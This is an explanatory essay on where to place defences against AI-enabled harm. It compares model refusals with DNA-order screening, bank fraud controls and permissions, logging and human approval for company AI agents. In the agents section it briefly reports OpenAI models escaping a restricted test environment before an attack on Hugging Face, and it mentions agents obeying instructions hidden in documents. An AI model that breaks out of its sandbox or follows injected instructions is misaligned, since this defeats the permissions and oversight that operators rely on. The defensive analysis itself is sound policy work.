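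Narayanan and Kapoor reject giving the model more context, such as access to the user's files and search history, as a safeguard. They argue that this breaks a basic rule of computer security, that a system should have access only to what it needs, and gives thieves a new way to steal personal data. They would put the main defences at later steps of an attack: email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training for phishing, and checks on people who buy the materials for biological weapons.

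The people who control these later steps also tend to know more than the developer. A bank can see that a payment is going to an account opened last week, and a DNA supplier has the customer's delivery address.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that as training gets cheaper, more and smaller groups will be able to train a capable model. Supervising all of them will become impractical, and the least careful will release models without safeguards. They therefore distinguish "capability-modifying" measures, which change what AI can do or who can use it, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given ability once people have it. Classifiers, trained refusals and verified access are all capability-modifying measures.

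Adaptive measures can work before, during or after an attack. In the paper's phishing example, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (defence), and keep false documents on its servers to mislead whoever steals them (remedy).

The two papers disagree about how much to rely on limits on AI itself. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement those limits, and recommend releasing new models in stages to give society more time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that trained refusals deter casual offenders, but they oppose most efforts to restrict powerful AI to a few people or organizations. They argue that such efforts deprive defenders of good tools and leave everyone dependent on a single safeguard.

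By 2026 open-weight models had narrowed the gap with closed models to months. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restricting access might help in the short run. Because the gap is so short, they want governments to use that time to strengthen defences. In 2025 they had also argued that automated bug-finding tends to favour defenders. That looks less certain after Project Glasswing, where open-source maintainers couldn't keep up with the reported flaws.

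### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

A language model can describe a virus but can't make one. As *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out, a designed protein poses a risk only once somebody produces it. Production often begins with an order for synthetic DNA. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, whose sequence tells a cell which proteins to build. A customer sends the supplier this sequence as text, and the supplier makes and ships the DNA.

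Before making a genetic sequence that a customer has ordered, a careful supplier uses screening software to compare it with a database of known sequences. If the closest match comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this as a rule-out test, meant to confirm that an order is safe. It also produces false positives, because dangerous microbes have many harmless genes.

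The supplier then checks the customer. Under British guidance summarised in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and update the customer's information every 18 months. For some sequences, customers must also prove that they can legally have the material. These checks let a government virologist get part of a dangerous virus for vaccine research but stop a stranger with no laboratory from getting it. This verified access to materials works even if the buyer used an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

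DNA suppliers began to adopt such checks in the late 2000s. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that one supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without properly vetting the buyer. The larger suppliers formed an association with common standards, partly to stop people from shopping around for a company that didn't check.

### How much does screening catch?

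Screening software recognises known threats well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent unlabelled test sequences to the developers of several tools. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly.

AI design tools make screening harder. They can change a protein's sequence while keeping its shape, and perhaps its function. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports tests in which every variant of some proteins got past at least one screening tool. After a software update, the tools flagged 97% of the variants.

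Someone might also order a rewritten protein's DNA in pieces. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins of concern into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through four screening tools. Two tools did about as well on fragments of 50 nucleotides as on whole sequences. The third missed many fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both improved.

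These results probably overstate how well the tools work. The researchers used only rewritten proteins that at least three of the four tools had already caught when screening them whole. They also counted a protein as caught if a tool flagged any one of its fragments, which is a fair measure for a supplier that receives all the fragments but not for one that receives only a few. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software.

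The software looks for resemblance to known proteins, so it would miss a working protein that hardly resembled any of them. Wittmann and colleagues think current design tools are largely unable to make such proteins, but they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as the tools improve. DNA screening works whichever chatbot a customer uses, but its effectiveness still depends on how far AI design tools have advanced.

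Suppliers that don't screen are a more immediate problem. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers, though others may screen without saying so. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, aims for over 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

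Suppose four in five DNA suppliers screen their orders, and each of those catches nine in ten dangerous ones. An attacker who picks one supplier at random has a 28% chance of getting the DNA. If the attacker tries three, the chance that at least one ships it rises to 63%, but the chance that at least one flags the order is 98%. Screening is therefore much more useful if suppliers report suspicious orders than if they only decline them. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can simply order from one of those, so Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want policies that leave outsiders unsure which companies might let an order through.

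### American, British and European rules

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with NIST-verified software, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

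It also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The machines must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that experts welcomed the policy but found several gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that people could buy many pieces of DNA from different suppliers, each too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy exempts machines already in use, and that people can alter an existing microbe without synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for all its new duties.

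Privately funded buyers are exempt too. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. Closed AI developers face the same problem, but governments can do more about it here because a DNA supplier can't be downloaded like an open-weight model. It needs premises, chemicals and a way to deliver its product, and governments can regulate any of these. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, which would remove their less careful rivals' advantage. Two bipartisan bills were before Congress in November.

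Britain's guidance, from October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would go further than the current American policy. Mehta and Hopkins report that every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen or face penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. They expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. American buyers account for 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to comply with US rules to keep them as customers, so Mehta and Hopkins think those rules could affect about half of all orders. The November policy can't have that full effect while it leaves out private buyers.

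The cost of screening may matter less in future. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated screening software and suggests that it could win over governments that have been reluctant to burden their own companies.

### Fraud and impersonation

Scammers can use AI to write thousands of convincing messages and imitate a familiar voice. Limits on closed models do little to prevent this, because each message may look innocent and open-weight models can write it too. Companies other than AI developers can still interrupt the fraud at later steps.

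A bank can compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, delay a payment that is unusual for that customer, and freeze accounts that collect money from many strangers. A telephone network can check whether a caller has the right to use the number on the screen, and block foreign calls that display a domestic number. An online platform can require a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in, and remove groups of new accounts that behave alike.

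Bank accounts are the scarcest thing a fraudster needs, and banks control them. Suppose a gang has 50 accounts, and each receives four payments before the bank freezes it. The gang can collect at most 200 payments, whether its AI writes 10,000 emails or a million. If banks freeze each account after two payments, the limit falls to 100. The gang could respond by targeting richer victims or opening more accounts with forged documents, so banks also have to check new customers carefully.

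Telephone networks and platforms can do less to stop the crime. Confirming that a call comes from a real number doesn't confirm that the speaker is the person they sound like. A platform can't easily spot a single careful impostor using a hijacked account.

Banks also have a stronger reason to prevent fraud where they bear the losses. Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to refund most people tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so a bank that lets fraudsters open accounts now pays for part of the damage. Without such a rule, the victim bears the loss, while the bank still has to pay for checks and placate customers whose legitimate payments it delays.

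There is much less evidence on how well these checks work against AI-assisted fraud than on how well DNA screening works. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that phishing defences became effective over decades of attacks by humans, but they don't measure how well those defences work against AI. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work when AI is involved. Checks that look for bad spelling or copied text will probably fail, but checking where the money goes doesn't depend on who wrote the email.

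### AI agents inside companies

A company that gives an AI agent access to its systems can limit the damage the agent does, whichever model it uses. The agent may misunderstand an instruction or follow one that an attacker has hidden in a document. The company can use largely the same controls as it would for a new employee.

Permissions determine what an agent can access. An agent that answers customers' questions about deliveries needs to read orders, but it doesn't need to see the payroll or delete anything. The company gives the agent its own account with only the necessary access. Software outside the model enforces this restriction, so it blocks any attempt to open the payroll, even if the model has no trained refusals.

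The company also keeps a log of every action, stored where the agent can't change it. Staff can use the log to find out how a mistake happened, reverse it and narrow the agent's permissions, but logging doesn't prevent the first mistake.

The agent has to wait for a person's approval before taking the riskiest actions. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and can pay up to $200 without asking. If 30 requests exceed that amount and an employee spends two minutes on each, approvals take an hour a day. If the company lowers the threshold to $50 and 300 requests exceed it, approvals take ten hours. Even with the $200 threshold, somebody who gained control of the agent could have it pay out $200 a thousand times, or $200,000 in a day. A separate cap of $30,000 on the daily total would prevent most of that loss without adding approvals.

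An employee who has approved hundreds of good requests may approve the next one without reading it. Bernardi and colleagues warn that people tend to defer to automated systems, and that capable systems may produce records too complicated for humans to check unaided. A company would then need other AI systems to help check the records, and those systems can also fail.

More capable agents are also harder to contain with software. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment before breaking in. Permissions work only if the model can't hack its way around them, so a company that switches to a model that is better at hacking should test its restrictions again.

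The same permissions help against an outsider's agent. If each credential stolen from Hugging Face had worked on fewer systems, the attacking agent could have reached less.

Companies have good reason to pay for these controls because they suffer much of the damage when an agent goes wrong. They are more likely to neglect harm to outsiders, such as customers whose data is leaked by an agent with too much access.

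### Comparing the safeguards

| Harm | Step controlled | Who controls it | Who pays | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a pathogen from synthetic DNA | Getting the DNA | DNA suppliers and makers of synthesizers | Suppliers, and customers through prices and delays | Orders to suppliers that don't screen, unfamiliar designs, microbes altered by other means |
| Payment fraud | Moving the money | Banks | Banks, and customers whose payments they delay | Cash, some cryptocurrency transfers, payments that look normal |
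| Impersonation | Making the call or using the account | Telephone networks and platforms | Networks, platforms and their users | Hijacked accounts, cloned voices on genuine numbers |
| Damage by a company's own AI agent | Reaching data and systems | The company | The company | Harm within the agent's permissions, careless approvals, flaws in the controls |

DNA suppliers and banks can block orders and payments from strangers. Limits on what an AI agent is permitted to do protect only the company that sets them, because an attacker who runs an agent on a rented server can give it any permissions the server allows.

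### Where no one controls a suitable step

People can cause some harms without using anything that a third party controls. For example, someone can use an open-weight image model on a home computer to make a fake sexual picture of a colleague, then share it in private messages. Platforms can remove public copies and courts can punish the person, but usually after the picture has begun to circulate. Bernardi and colleagues note that open-weight models have already caused this kind of harm.

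In other cases the conversation itself causes the harm, as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user. No supplier or bank is involved, so only whoever runs the model can intervene. Open-weight competition matters less here because most of these users aren't looking for a model that will hurt them.

A cyberattack has to exploit a weakness in the victim's systems. The owner could repair that weakness, but there are millions of owners. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk because many are poorly defended.

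Defences at many sites can cost far more than a filter at one developer. Suppose it costs $100,000 to secure each of 5,000 hospitals, or $500 million in all, while a filter on the leading closed models costs $5 million a month in computing and false positives. If open-weight models catch up after six months, the filter will have cost only $30 million, but the hospitals will still be vulnerable. Better hospital security would keep working, and it would also stop attackers who had never used a closed model. The filter is a cheap way to delay attackers, provided that somebody secures the hospitals in the meantime.

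The difference in cost between early and late defences is even greater in biology, where checking a DNA order costs very little compared with fighting an epidemic. Gronvall still wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, because screening can't catch everything and these measures also help against natural outbreaks.

Bengio and colleagues warn that each organisation will tend to spend too little on such defences because the benefits are so widely spread. As an example of current funding, they cite UK AI Security Institute grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

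Governments have a similar problem. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that stronger defences require legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. They see this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking. The difficulty of building these defences is also a reason for developers not to drop a limit merely because a better safeguard is possible elsewhere. The American screening policy, for instance, will be only partly in force until October 2027.

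Limits on the model therefore remain the main protection against harm in the conversation itself, and against new hacking abilities during the months before defenders have repaired enough software. They are almost the only early protection against fake images that people share privately, but a weak one, since free image models without limits already exist. In biology, they are a second barrier behind DNA screening as long as a project depends on ordering DNA. They become the main barrier when a model helps somebody grow or alter a microbe they already have, because there is no DNA order to screen.
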